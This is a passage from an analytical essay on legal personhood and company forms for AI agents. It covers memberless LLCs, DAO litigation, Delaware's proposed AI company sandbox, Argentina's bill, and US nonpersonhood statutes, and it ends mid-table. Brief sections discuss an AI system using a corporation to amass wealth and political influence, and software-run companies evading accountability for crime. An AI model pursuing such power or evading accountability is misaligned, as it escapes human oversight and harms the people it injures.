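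Critics, among them the lawyer Matthew Scherer, doubt that a court would accept the result. An operating agreement is supposed to be an agreement among members, and the company would have no members left. The 90 days seem meant for finding a new member, and legislators who wanted flexible rules for small businesses are unlikely to have meant to let software run a company that nobody owned.

Bayern has the better argument on the wording of the law, but his critics have the better one on its purpose. When the two have conflicted, judges have sometimes followed the wording and sometimes the purpose. The law lords accepted Salomon's six nominal shareholders because the Companies Act required nothing more, but a century later they read extra words into the definition of an embryo to serve the statute's purpose. No court seems to have ruled on the kind of LLC Bayern describes.

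Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepted Bayern's reading in 2018 and thought it dangerous. He pointed out that American states generally do not know who controls the companies they register, so a company run by software could pass for any other. A court might therefore never get the chance to rule on one. He expected such companies to do best in crime, where having no human controller to punish is an advantage. He also thought no state could stop them by itself, because companies can easily move and states compete for their fees.

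### Organisations that chose no legal form

While Bayern and his critics argued about software that had its own company, other people were using software to run businesses without forming a company. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) holds its assets on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Token holders vote on proposals, and programs called smart contracts carry out the result, for example by releasing money. Despite the word "autonomous", people make most of the important decisions.

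Wyoming let DAOs register as LLCs from July 2021. A DAO had to identify the smart contracts that managed it, and could declare itself managed by algorithm only if somebody could update those contracts. If it took no action for a year, it dissolved. Few of the largest DAOs registered. Some of their founders disliked central registers on principle, and others hoped an organisation with no legal form would be hard to sue.

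In August 2021 the founders of bZeroX, a company that let users trade cryptocurrencies with borrowed money, handed control of its software to a DAO, later called Ooki DAO. One founder told users that the change would prepare the business for new regulation. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, settled with the company and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO for running an illegal trading platform.

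The CFTC needed a defendant, so it described the DAO as an unincorporated association, a label the law uses for groups such as clubs that have never registered. It counted everyone who had used their tokens to vote as a member. It delivered the lawsuit by posting the papers in the help chat on the DAO's website and in its online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this method of delivery, though he also had the CFTC serve the two founders as token holders. Industry groups filed briefs against the CFTC's theory, but nobody appeared for the DAO. In June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment, imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website shut down.

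A second Californian case went further. Andrew Samuels had lost money on tokens in Lido DAO, which pools users' cryptocurrency to earn rewards on the Ethereum blockchain, and claimed that the tokens were unregistered securities. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Lido could be a general partnership. The law treats people who run a business together for profit as a general partnership if they choose no other legal form, and each partner is liable for all of its debts. Chhabria let the claim proceed against three investment firms that had allegedly helped to run Lido, but dismissed it against a fourth because Samuels had alleged too little about its role. The ruling did not establish that anyone owed Samuels money.

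Both judges applied old legal categories for groups that have not formally organised, and didn't need a theory of what a DAO is to do so. These categories were much harsher than the one Wyoming had offered. Under them, a small token holder who voted once in a DAO might, in principle, share liability for its debts. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, dissented from the decision to sue Ooki and objected to making people liable because they had voted.

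Wyoming's second DAO statute took effect in July 2024, three years after the first, with two lawsuits in between. It created the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, for groups of at least 100 members. Such an association can trade but cannot share out its profits, and its members are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. The second statute fitted the big DAOs better than the first, which had treated a DAO as a small company with unusual management. Uniswap, one of the largest DAOs, adopted the new form in 2025.

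### How Delaware's AI company would work

More than two million companies have their legal home in Delaware. In July 2026 its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, proposed a new legal form for AI agents with John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal and compliance work. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that banning autonomous commerce would fail and that the law should "wrap AI in legal form". Injured people can then sue a company that has a name, a bank balance and a log of its decisions.

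They cite a 2023 essay in *Science* in which Nay and the law professor Daniel Gervais argued, much as Bayern had, that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. Patibanda-Sanchez had earlier taken a different view of her own state, Delaware. Government Technology reports that she told the state's AI Commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in its rules.

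The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a 36-page draft dated 2 June, with the sponsor's name still blank. It would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC) but allow it only in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which firms try something new under supervision with some rules relaxed.

Suppose a Delaware software firm wants an AI agent to sell coding services. It applies to a committee, describes the risks, lists any state rules it wants waived, and shows that it can switch the agent off. The committee normally decides within 30 days. It can waive a rule only if the agency that enforces it agrees. If the committee approves, the firm forms an AIC, becomes its sole member and puts in cash. The agent then manages the business and must record its every action. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must tell them that it is part of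 a temporary test, that Delaware does not endorse it, and where they can complain. The test can last up to 24 months. An AIC can pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

Bayern's fourth step would not work for an AIC, which dissolves if it has no member. A member who dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt is no longer a member. If the AIC loses its AI agent, the member has to run the business until it appoints a replacement, which it must do within 30 days. Delaware would therefore have companies without human managers, but each would still have an owner.

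The draft also addresses the many legal wrongs that depend on what somebody knew or intended. A court would presume that an AI agent knows whatever it stores or can derive from its training, and that it intends any consequence an ordinarily prudent human would foresee. The court could then rule on knowledge and intent without deciding whether the software has a mind.

The AI agent itself would own nothing. The AIC would be the legal person, so statutes in other states that bar AI personhood would not obviously stop an AIC from trading there. (For convenience, the draft does define "person" to include an AI agent wherever the word refers to the manager.)

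Some provisions look unfinished. An AIC may test its business only with "entities", and the draft does not count an individual as an entity. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC sell to companies but not to the public. The drafters may not have meant this, since they also provide for consumer complaints. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue at its agent's direction, but under the draft only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights.

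### The liability shield

The member would not owe the AIC's debts unless it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let the AIC do business that it knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that this protection would be the incentive to take part.

Critics have concentrated on the shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called it too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026), on a website for corporate lawyers, asked why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. He also noted that Ann Lipton, another law professor, had questioned whether the shield would work at all.

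The text gives some support to Lipton's doubt. The member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized", which means among other things that its assets exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount. If they fall short, the member must put in more, and the AIC's creditors can enforce this duty. If an AIC with $100,000 negligently causes $2 million of damage, the member apparently has to contribute almost the full $2 million. But another clause provides that a member does not owe the AIC's debts, "by way of contribution or otherwise", merely because it is the member. A court would have to decide which clause prevails.

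A careful owner could avoid the question. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that a person or an entity can be the member, but only entities formed in Delaware can apply to the sandbox. The member would therefore be a company too, and its own shareholders would have limited liability. If the member has no money, a duty to contribute is worth little to the AIC's victims. The committee must check the member's finances when the member applies, so the victims' protection depends largely on how thorough that check is and whether the committee repeats it.

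The draft gives no figure for the minimum capital. The Secretary of State would set it.

### Who designs the test, and who marks it

That official would run the programme, chair the committee and appoint two of its ten voting members. The others would include the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, and lawyers and AI specialists appointed by the governor. Applicants could not appeal against a refusal, and a court could not review the committee's rules under the usual procedures. The public could not use freedom of information law to see what companies submitted. By contrast, when the NIH was relaxing its recombinant DNA rules, it published each proposal for comment and considered it in public.

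Norm Ai leads the partnership that is developing the framework for industry. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, sees a problem with this, because the Secretary of State would run the programme and wrote the proposal with the head of a company that is helping to develop it. An early version of the article was headlined *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. By the next day the headline credited only Delaware, though the text still disclosed the partnership.

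None of this shows that the proposal is bad, and a state can hardly write rules for AI agents without talking to people who build them. But Norm Ai may well gain if the test succeeds, and so would Delaware, which already gets about a third of its revenue from company taxes and fees. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The draft does not provide for an evaluator with no stake in the outcome, whose findings would be more convincing.

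The law would lapse 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it, and they might have to vote on renewal before they had read the results of the sandbox. The state could take six months to start the sandbox, which would then run for 30 months and end just as the law lapsed. The committee's final report is due up to six months after the last test ends, and its interim reports are optional. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the legislature would have a full record for its decision, but these dates do not guarantee it.

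Supporters answer that AI agents are already doing business. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna has chosen the stock, set the prices and hired staff since April. The shop shows how soon the question arrived, but it is an awkward argument for a new legal form because it opened without one. Luna lacks the special statute that an AIC's member would have, limiting liability for what the agent does.

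In October James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for the state's safety assessments and details of industry's role in the plan. He warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI programmes. As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the draft bill. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027.

### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

In May 2026, President Javier Milei's government announced a bolder plan as part of a general rewrite of Argentine company law. It promoted the idea of "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots. These companies could sign contracts and hold assets, and would not need human shareholders.

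The bill's text was less bold than its promotion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that even the most autonomous kind of company, which resembled a DAO, would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability, but only for its obligations at formation. A company's worst debts usually come later, so the promoter's liability would do little to protect a person whom the company injures in its third year.

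Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, was due to present the bill to a Senate committee on 24 June, according to ANR's *El Senado debate la reforma de sociedades* (2026). The debate then stalled until August, when Ybarra (2026) reported in *El oficialismo saca del congelador el proyecto de ley de sociedades* that the governing party had revived the bill despite the criticism. Specialists who appeared before the committee disagreed about it.

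The government then gave way on the main point. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies would need somebody responsible for them, and that their management would have to include a person competent to control the automated systems. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) concludes that this rules out a company with no human participation, but it may not, because the responsible person could be a legal person, such as another company. Whether any human took part would then depend largely on who ran that second company. On 20 August the bill was still in committee, with more hearings planned.

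| | Bayern's LLC | Delaware's draft | Argentina's original bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | None | One member, always | Optional |
| Human involvement | None after the founder resigns | A named contact, and whoever runs the member | A representative and a promoter |
| Who pays if the company cannot | Nobody | The member, in some cases | The promoter, for obligations at formation |
| Position | Untested in court | Not introduced by 19 November 2026 | Under revision in August 2026 |

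### Harari's warning

The historian Yuval Noah Harari warns in *Nexus* (2024) that American corporations are already legal persons with a right to free speech. An AI system that controlled one could earn money, perhaps becoming the richest person in the country, and use it to hire lawyers and pay for political campaigns, including campaigns for more rights for AI.

An AI-run company could claim constitutional rights because of its legal form, even though no legislature had decided to give them to an AI system. Judges extended these rights to corporations without asking who managed them, and in *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court let corporations spend unlimited amounts on election advertising not coordinated with a candidate. Delaware's draft reserves the power to change or repeal the law for existing AICs, much as Justice Story suggested in *Dartmouth College*, but a state cannot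 use that power to take away a federal constitutional right.

Harari's warning applies much better to Bayern's LLC, or to an Argentine company with no shareholders, than to an AIC. The member of an AIC can take out surplus profits and dissolve the company at any time, so an AI agent could spend the money on its own cause only as long as the member tolerated it. Political spending by an AIC would mostly raise the familiar problem of rich people using companies to influence elections.

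### A hundred small companies and one model

A more immediate problem is that an AI-run company costs almost nothing to create. In a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that this lets owners split a business among many companies with little money in each. If all of them use the same model, he argues, one defect can make them all cause harm at once.

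An invented example illustrates the two effects. An owner has 100 AI agents, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of causing $500,000 of damage. Together they cause an average of $500,000 of damage a year. The owner begins each year with $1 million of capital, and can put it all in one company or $10,000 in each of 100 companies.

If there is one company, it can pay in full unless there are more than two accidents in a year, and it pays about $450,000 a year on average. If there are 100 companies, each accident bankrupts one of them, and the victim gets $10,000. There is one accident in an average year, so the owner loses $10,000 and the victims lose $490,000.

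This changes how careful the owner will be. Suppose $100,000 a year of extra testing would halve the number of accidents. The testing would save the owner of the single company about $200,000 a year, so it is worth buying, but it would save the owner of the 100 companies only $5,000.

Now suppose that all 100 agents use one model and fail only together, because of a hidden defect. This happens in one year out of a hundred and causes $50 million of damage. The average damage is still $500,000 a year, but the single company has only $1 million to pay with when the agents fail.

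| Average paid by the owner per year | Separate accidents | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| One company with $1 million | About $450,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 companies with $10,000 each | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Forbidding owners to split their businesses would thus solve only the first problem. The model's developer is best placed to find a shared defect, but Zucca argues that it bears only a small part of the harm under current rules. He concludes that developers would have to cover nearly all the losses that companies using their models cannot pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work a developer does, the developer would have to bear all the harm its defects cause. For comparison, lenders who bundle loans and sell them to investors must keep at least 5 per cent of the risk.

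Capital rules may not help much either. Insurers in Europe must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A similar rule would make the owner in the example prepare for a disaster expected once a century, but not for one expected once in 300 years.

The argument is most persuasive when applied to people who never chose to deal with the company. A supplier who receives Delaware's disclosures can ask for payment in advance, as Salomon's leather merchants could have done, at least in theory, but a cyclist knocked down by an AI-run delivery service has no such protection. Zucca's remedy might lead developers to withdraw models or charge much more for them, and a developer that gives its model away would have no income from which to pay claims. Delaware's draft adopts neither of his main proposals. It sets capital requirements company by company and does not make the model's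 developer liable, though the committee could turn away an owner who applied to form a hundred AICs.

### Arresting the ship

Admiralty law has long dealt with owners who are out of reach by allowing claims against the ship itself. A creditor can bring such a claim if a ship damages a pier or its owner does not pay for repairs. A court officer arrests the ship in port, and the court sells it to pay the claim unless the owner posts security. In *Harmony v. United States* (1844), the US Supreme Court treated the *Malek Adhel* as the offender after its captain attacked other ships, and upheld its forfeiture even though the owners were innocent.

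Ports have continued to arrest ships even though judges have never agreed on whether the ship is really the defendant. American courts have often written as though it is, while the House of Lords held in 1997 that the owners are the true parties to a claim against a ship.

The comparison suggests that a legal system could hold an AI-run company to account without finding the people behind it, if there is something valuable to seize. A ship is large, expensive and hard to copy, and it must eventually enter a port. Software has none of these features, so a court that seized one copy of an AI agent would take little from an owner who had another. The court can usefully seize the company's money instead, and Delaware's requirement that an AIC hold a minimum amount in cash, with no charge on the account, would serve that purpose. An anonymous DAO with its funds on a blockchain is harder to reach,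 because a court cannot move the funds without the keys, although it can order a website to close, as Orrick did.

Even with a ship, there may be too little left to seize. Under an American statute of 1851, owners who were not personally at fault could limit their liability to the value of the ship after the accident plus the freight it had earned. After the *Titanic* sank, its owners argued that this came to about $92,000. About $5,000 of that was the value of the recovered lifeboats, and the rest was passage money and freight.

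## Electronic persons in Europe and nonpersonhood statutes in the United States

An AI system that runs a company uses the company's legal personhood. A legislature could also make the system itself a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for an assessment of that idea, but the idea was not adopted. Since 2022 four American states have passed nonpersonhood statutes to rule out AI personhood, though two of them do much less than the press has reported.

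### What the European Parliament asked for

Mady Delvaux, a socialist member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted the proposal. The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be 'electronic persons'* reported that the Parliament's legal affairs committee passed it easily in January 2017. The full Parliament adopted it on 16 February by more than three votes to one, according to its official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*.

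The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) mainly addressed who would pay for damage caused by robots. It accepts that existing law works when a victim can trace the harm to a manufacturer, owner or user who could have foreseen it. But a robot that learns from its own experience may do something that none of them could have foreseen.

The Parliament therefore asked the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, to consider remedies that included compulsory insurance like that for cars, a compensation fund, and a register linking each robot to its fund. It also asked the Commission to consider "a specific legal status for robots in the long run", as quoted in Out-Law's *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*. The most sophisticated autonomous robots could then become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they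 caused.

The Parliament's request was a modest one about a duty to pay damages, and it did not suggest that robots could feel anything or deserved rights for their own sake. It is hard to see what the status would have added, because a robot can pay damages only if somebody has given it money, and the insurance and the fund would have supplied that money without making the robot a person.

The Parliament also wanted a common definition of smart robots that required "at least a minor physical support". A chatbot running in a data centre arguably doesn't meet that requirement. If the EU had legislated on this basis, the definition might not have covered the AI systems that most people now use.

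In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics published an open letter urging the Commission to reject electronic personhood. They thought the Parliament had overestimated the abilities of even the best robots, partly because of science fiction. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model, because treating a robot like a natural person would give it human rights, and a company or a trust needs human beings to direct it. One signatory, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, accused manufacturers of trying to escape responsibility for their machines.

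The argument about models shows that a robot would be a new kind of legal person, but companies were also a new kind when the law first recognized them. Sharkey's objection is more serious, because a robot with a small fund could shield its maker from liability, much as a company with little capital shields its owner.

The Parliament had only asked for a study of the new status, and the Commission never proposed it, so there was no law to repeal. In 2019 the Commission's expert group on liability found the status unnecessary, since existing persons could be held liable for the harm. In October 2020 the Parliament adopted another resolution, which stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU has since put duties on companies that build or use AI and extended its product liability rules to software, for products sold from 9 December 2026.

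### A citizen without papers

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. Critics pointed out that Saudi women still needed a male guardian's permission to exercise many of their rights. Citizenship normally implies legal personhood, but Liebman notes that the government has never released a document to support the announcement, and thinks it was probably a publicity stunt. There is also no sign that Sophia can own property or sue, so the grant seems to have had no legal effect.

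### Idaho: animals, trees and tractors

In February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Representative Tammy Nichols introduced a bill in Idaho to deny personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". A committee approved it, although read literally it also denied personhood to human beings, who are animals, and arguably to companies, as inanimate objects. The House returned the bill to committee on 25 February, according to LegiScan's *ID H0647* (2022), and Nichols followed with a replacement that specified "nonhuman animals" and protected companies.

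Under the replacement bill, "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The House passed it 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5, and the governor signed it on 31 March. Liebman's introduction traces the law to the first bill, House Bill 647, but his detailed history and the official record, Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022), show that House Bill 720 became law.

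The protection for companies covers entities that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022. Read literally, it excludes any company formed since. A court would surely read it as covering the kinds of entity recognised by then, which would include new corporations. It is less clear how the law would treat a new kind of entity, such as Delaware's proposed AI company.

AI was a side issue in the debate over Idaho's bill. Nichols said that groups were using personhood to keep people from exploiting natural resources, and that the farming industry had raised the issue because it feared livestock would be given rights. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, which supported the bill, defended it as protecting the right to own animals, resources and technology. The Associated Press's *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'* quotes Nichols as saying, "We don't want our children to be inferior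 to artificial intelligences."

When asked, Nichols said none of this was happening in Idaho and called the bill "proactive". The examples came from elsewhere: a tree in Georgia that supposedly owns itself, an orangutan that supposedly kept its foreign legal personhood after moving to Florida, and a planned Texas brothel whose robots were to have workers' rights. Liebman finds all three legally inaccurate. "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count," James Patrick argued in the Senate debate.

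### North Dakota: a ban that became a definition

North Dakota's bill of January 2023 was at first broader than Idaho's. Deleted text in a marked-up copy of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* provided that AI, animals, inanimate objects, environmental elements, corporations and government bodies "may not be granted personhood", or any right that comes with it. A second clause, closely modelled on Idaho's, protected entities that the state already recognised, so existing companies would have kept their personhood, but new ones might have been denied it.

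In March the Senate Judiciary Committee deleted all of this and amended the general definition of "person" in the state's code instead. As enacted, House Bill No. 1361 (2023) defines a person as an individual, an organisation or a government body, and adds that the word "does not include" AI, animals, inanimate objects or environmental elements. (The drafters wrote "an animal" without "nonhuman", the word Idaho had needed, but the definition expressly includes individuals, so human beings are safe.)

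Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) described this as a law "banning legal personhood for AI". Liebman reads it as only a definition, and he is right. The senators removed a prohibition from the text. An AI system cannot rely on a North Dakota statute that lets a "person" sue or hold a licence, but the law does not stop the legislature from giving AI systems rights, or a court from recognising a right that comes from outside the code.

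### Utah: a ban on recognition

Utah's law of March 2024 is the strictest of the four. Under it, courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven categories of thing. Washington legislators copied this list after the Everett river vote.

Representative Walt Brooks, the sponsor, said the idea came from a constituent and seemed silly at first. He then read about personhood online and concluded that lawyers and environmentalists were using it as a weapon. Opponents spoke mainly about the Great Salt Lake, which is shrinking. One cited a university poll in which 60 per cent of Utahns supported using rights of nature to protect the lake.

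The bill defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations either of an individual or of "a person other than an individual", which covers companies, and it does not list companies among the things that cannot have legal personhood. Brooks was therefore wrong to tell senators that the bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it".

The definition also does not settle whether a single right amounts to personhood. Senator Michael Kennedy thought the legislature could still give the lake a right to function without making it a person. That is possible on the bundle view of personhood but not on the orthodox view, under which any right is enough. If a Utah court applies the statute to a law that gives an AI system one narrow right, it will have to choose between the two views.

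### Tennessee, and how many states there are

Tennessee's law is a definition, like North Dakota's, and is the first of the four to deal only with machines. State Representative Michele Reneau and State Senator Mark Pody wanted to exclude AI from the legal meanings of "person", "life" and "natural person", according to Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). But the law's official caption, reproduced by the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, mentions only "person" as used in the state's code. The House passed it by 93 votes to 2 and the Senate by 26 to 6. The law firm Orrick dates it to 23 April 2026.

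AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in twelve states since 2022 and says that all four laws ban AI personhood. More accurately, two ban it and two define a word. The count of twelve states is plausible. In June, The Regulatory Review counted at least nine: the four with laws, plus Ohio, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Wisconsin also had a bill, and *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (Terjesen and Ryall, 2026) adds Pennsylvania, which makes eleven. Kentucky would probably be the thirteenth, since a legislator there announced a bill two weeks after AI Frontiers published its count.

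The larger numbers combine two kinds of measure. Some only deny AI systems legal status, while others also declare as fact that AI systems are not sentient, meaning that they cannot feel or experience anything. No state had enacted such a declaration by September 2026.

| State | Position | What AI is denied | Declares AI non-sentient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law, 2022 | Any grant of personhood | No |
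| North Dakota | Law, 2023 | The word "person" in the state's code | No |
| Utah | Law, 2024 | Any grant or recognition of personhood | No |
| Tennessee | Law, 2026 | The word "person" in the state's code | No |
| Ohio | Bill | Personhood, marriage, property, company office | Yes |
| Missouri | Bill | The same | Yes |
| Wisconsin | Bill, not enacted | Marriage, and legal rights and responsibilities generally | Yes |

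In March 2026, Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for what The Regulatory Review calls an AI consciousness bill, but the bill was not among the laws in force in September. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, described its aim in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, saying that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would".

### Ohio's declaration

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, sponsored by Thaddeus Claggett, declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". Under the bill, no AI system may "be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". Its definition of AI covers any software that can simulate humanlike learning or problem solving, including by following fixed rules, so it would cover a chess program.

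Most of the bill is about responsibility. An AI system could not own property or serve as a director or manager, and anything it produced would belong to whoever was responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". These may be three different companies, and the bill does not specify which would own the output. Britain's rule for computer-generated works has the same gap. The owner or user would be liable for any harm the system caused, and the developer for defects. Calling a system "aligned" would not remove that liability. A victim could also hold liable a parent company that had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary, which is one answer to an owner who splits a business among a hundred small companies.

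These provisions would help with the problem that worried the European Parliament, since a victim could claim compensation from an owner without showing that the owner could have foreseen the harm. None of them depends on whether AI is conscious, so Ohio's legislators could remove the declaration of non-sentience without changing who pays for accidents.

The declaration adds a claim that evidence could later contradict. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. That estimate is a guess about something nobody knows how to test, but it doesn't support a flat denial. Legislatures created a similar problem in brain death law when they presented a choice about legal protection as a biological finding. Idaho's statute avoids this problem because it concerns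 personhood, which the state can choose whether to grant.

### Religion, liability and shared wording

When asked how anyone could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Claggett cited *imago dei*, the doctrine that human beings are made in God's image. AI Frontiers also quotes Claggett as saying that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human". This position does not rest on what AI systems can do, so new evidence about their abilities would not affect it. Claggett's reasoning is a better argument against treating AI as human than against giving it legal personhood, which churches and companies already have.

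Not all religious groups have supported these laws. The North Dakota House Human Services Committee's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023), published with the Senate's record, show that a Christian family organisation backed the bill, arguing that rights come from God. The state's Catholic Conference opposed it at the Senate hearing, before the committee replaced the ban with a definition.

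In the same record, an electrical engineer made the argument about liability, writing that "if there is no person and bank account to sue", people could use AI without consequences. He also wanted corporations to lose their personhood, for much the same reason. The North Dakota sponsor, Cole Christensen, had been reading an article from the World Economic Forum about legal personhood for nature, and another about AI inventors. In Oklahoma, Maynard wanted to stop companies blaming accidents on their AI.

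The sponsors of Tennessee's bill mentioned chatbots on ballots, robot chief executives, and people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to AI companions. The deaths are a serious reason to regulate companion chatbots, but denying chatbots legal personhood does not stop teenagers from becoming just as attached to them.

Legislators copied freely from one another. North Dakota borrowed from Idaho, and bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri reuse Utah's eleven categories and its definitions. Another Missouri bill, *HB 1746*, matches Ohio's almost point by point, including the phrases "ethically trained" and "value locked". Three supporters in North Dakota also submitted the same sentence about computers, animals and nature degrading human dignity.

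*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research into these bills, finds ample evidence of coordination between states and little input from experts on AI or consciousness. Copying is normal in American lawmaking. The states adopted a uniform law on brain death in much the same way, but commissioners, doctors and lawyers had argued over that text before the states received it.

Liebman connects the statutes with far-right politics and calls the sponsors' warnings a moral panic. The early votes partly support this, since Democrats cast 34 of the 39 votes against the bills in Idaho and Utah. The later bills fit less well. Hardly anyone in the Tennessee or Oklahoma House voted no, and the Kentucky bill comes from a Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, who wants to establish that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure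 AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Opposition seems to have shrunk as the bills' focus shifted from rivers and animals to software.

### The challenge to Utah's law

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, sued Utah over H.B. 249 in January 2025. In support of the bill, Brooks had cited the group's attempt in court to free an elephant named Happy from the Bronx Zoo. The group's main argument, set out in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* (Davis, 2025), is that the law breaches the state constitution's separation of powers. Judges develop the common law case by case, and the group argues that a legislature takes over their role when it tells them in advance what they may not recognise.

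The state asked for the case to be dismissed, and in May 2025 the court dismissed it on justiciability grounds, meaning it was not a dispute a court could properly decide. The judge did not rule on whether the law is constitutional. The Regulatory Review described the case as pending in June 2026, but Liebman cites the dismissal by date.

The main argument looks hard to win. Legislatures routinely override the common law, as when they replaced injured workers' negligence suits with workers' compensation. The argument would be stronger if a court had to decide whether the state constitution gave some right to an animal or an AI system, because an ordinary statute cannot take away a constitutional right.

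### The case for deciding now

Sponsors of nonpersonhood statutes have a better case than their examples suggest. Pody wanted to draw the line "while AI is still in its infancy", and the Collingridge dilemma is a reason to act that early for anyone who thinks AI personhood is a bad idea. At present no AI system has rights and no business depends on AI systems having them, but companies would defend electronic persons once they had invested in them.

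The history of American corporations also supports the sponsors' case. The Supreme Court gave corporations constitutional protection without an opinion, and Americans have argued about it ever since. A legislature that decides the question openly, with recorded votes, does better. Liebman objects that courts keep telling advocates for animals to take their case to legislators. It seems unfair to blame legislators in Idaho and Utah for deciding a question that judges had left to them.

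Withholding personhood may also be easier to reverse than granting it. Utah can grant personhood later if it is wrong to withhold it now. But if a state made AI systems persons, owners could copy them by the million, and the copies might hold property and contracts that a court could not easily undo. AI Frontiers, which opposes the bills, accepts that legal rights could help a dangerous system gain wealth and power.

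Opponents reply that personhood might make AI systems safer. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued that advanced systems should be able to own property and make contracts, which would give them something to lose by breaking the law. Nobody has shown that an AI system would respond to a fine as a company does, but a state that rules out every form of personhood cannot test the idea. Opponents also reply that waiting would do harm if some systems turned out to have interests of their own. This argument is strongest against the declarations of non-sentience, since a state can protect something from cruelty without making it a person, as it does with dogs.

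### Whether the question is closed

All four nonpersonhood laws are ordinary statutes, which a later legislature can repeal by majority vote. This is true even of Utah's, which purports to bind the legislature. Tony Rost's claim in The Regulatory Review that every such law "closes the question of AI personhood permanently" is therefore wrong in law. Rost is right that none of them has a sunset clause or requires a review, but most statutes have neither.

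An AI system may also be able to use a company's personhood. None of the four laws expressly stops software from managing a company, and AI Frontiers notes that someone might set up such a company to see what happens. The legal scholar Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI operates. Ohio's and Missouri's bills would void any appointment of an AI manager.

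Idaho and Utah laws stop state judges from recognising AI systems as persons. Judges were never likely to do so, since the American judges in Banteka's study mostly relied on a statute when they called something a person. The laws therefore change little for now, which weakens both the sponsors' claims of urgency and the critics' reasons for alarm.

Rost's claim is more persuasive as a prediction about politics. Alabama's legislature took nineteen days to protect IVF clinics because patients were losing treatment and could vote. AI systems cannot vote, and those with the most to gain from repealing nonpersonhood statutes may be companies that want their software to be blamed instead of them.

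## What the cases share, where they differ, and how much they can prove

Idaho ruled out AI personhood within two months of the first bill, while Britain took twelve years after the first IVF birth to pass a law on embryos. The table lists the eight cases, with two rows for rivers because New Zealand and India treated them so differently. The time to rule runs from the triggering event to the first binding rule.

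| Case | Triggering event | First binding rule | Time to rule | Who acted | Category or proxy test | First failure | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate rights (US) | Railway tax suits, 1882 | Supreme Court practice, 1886–89 | 4 to 7 years | Court | "Person" | No reasons, 1886 | In force |
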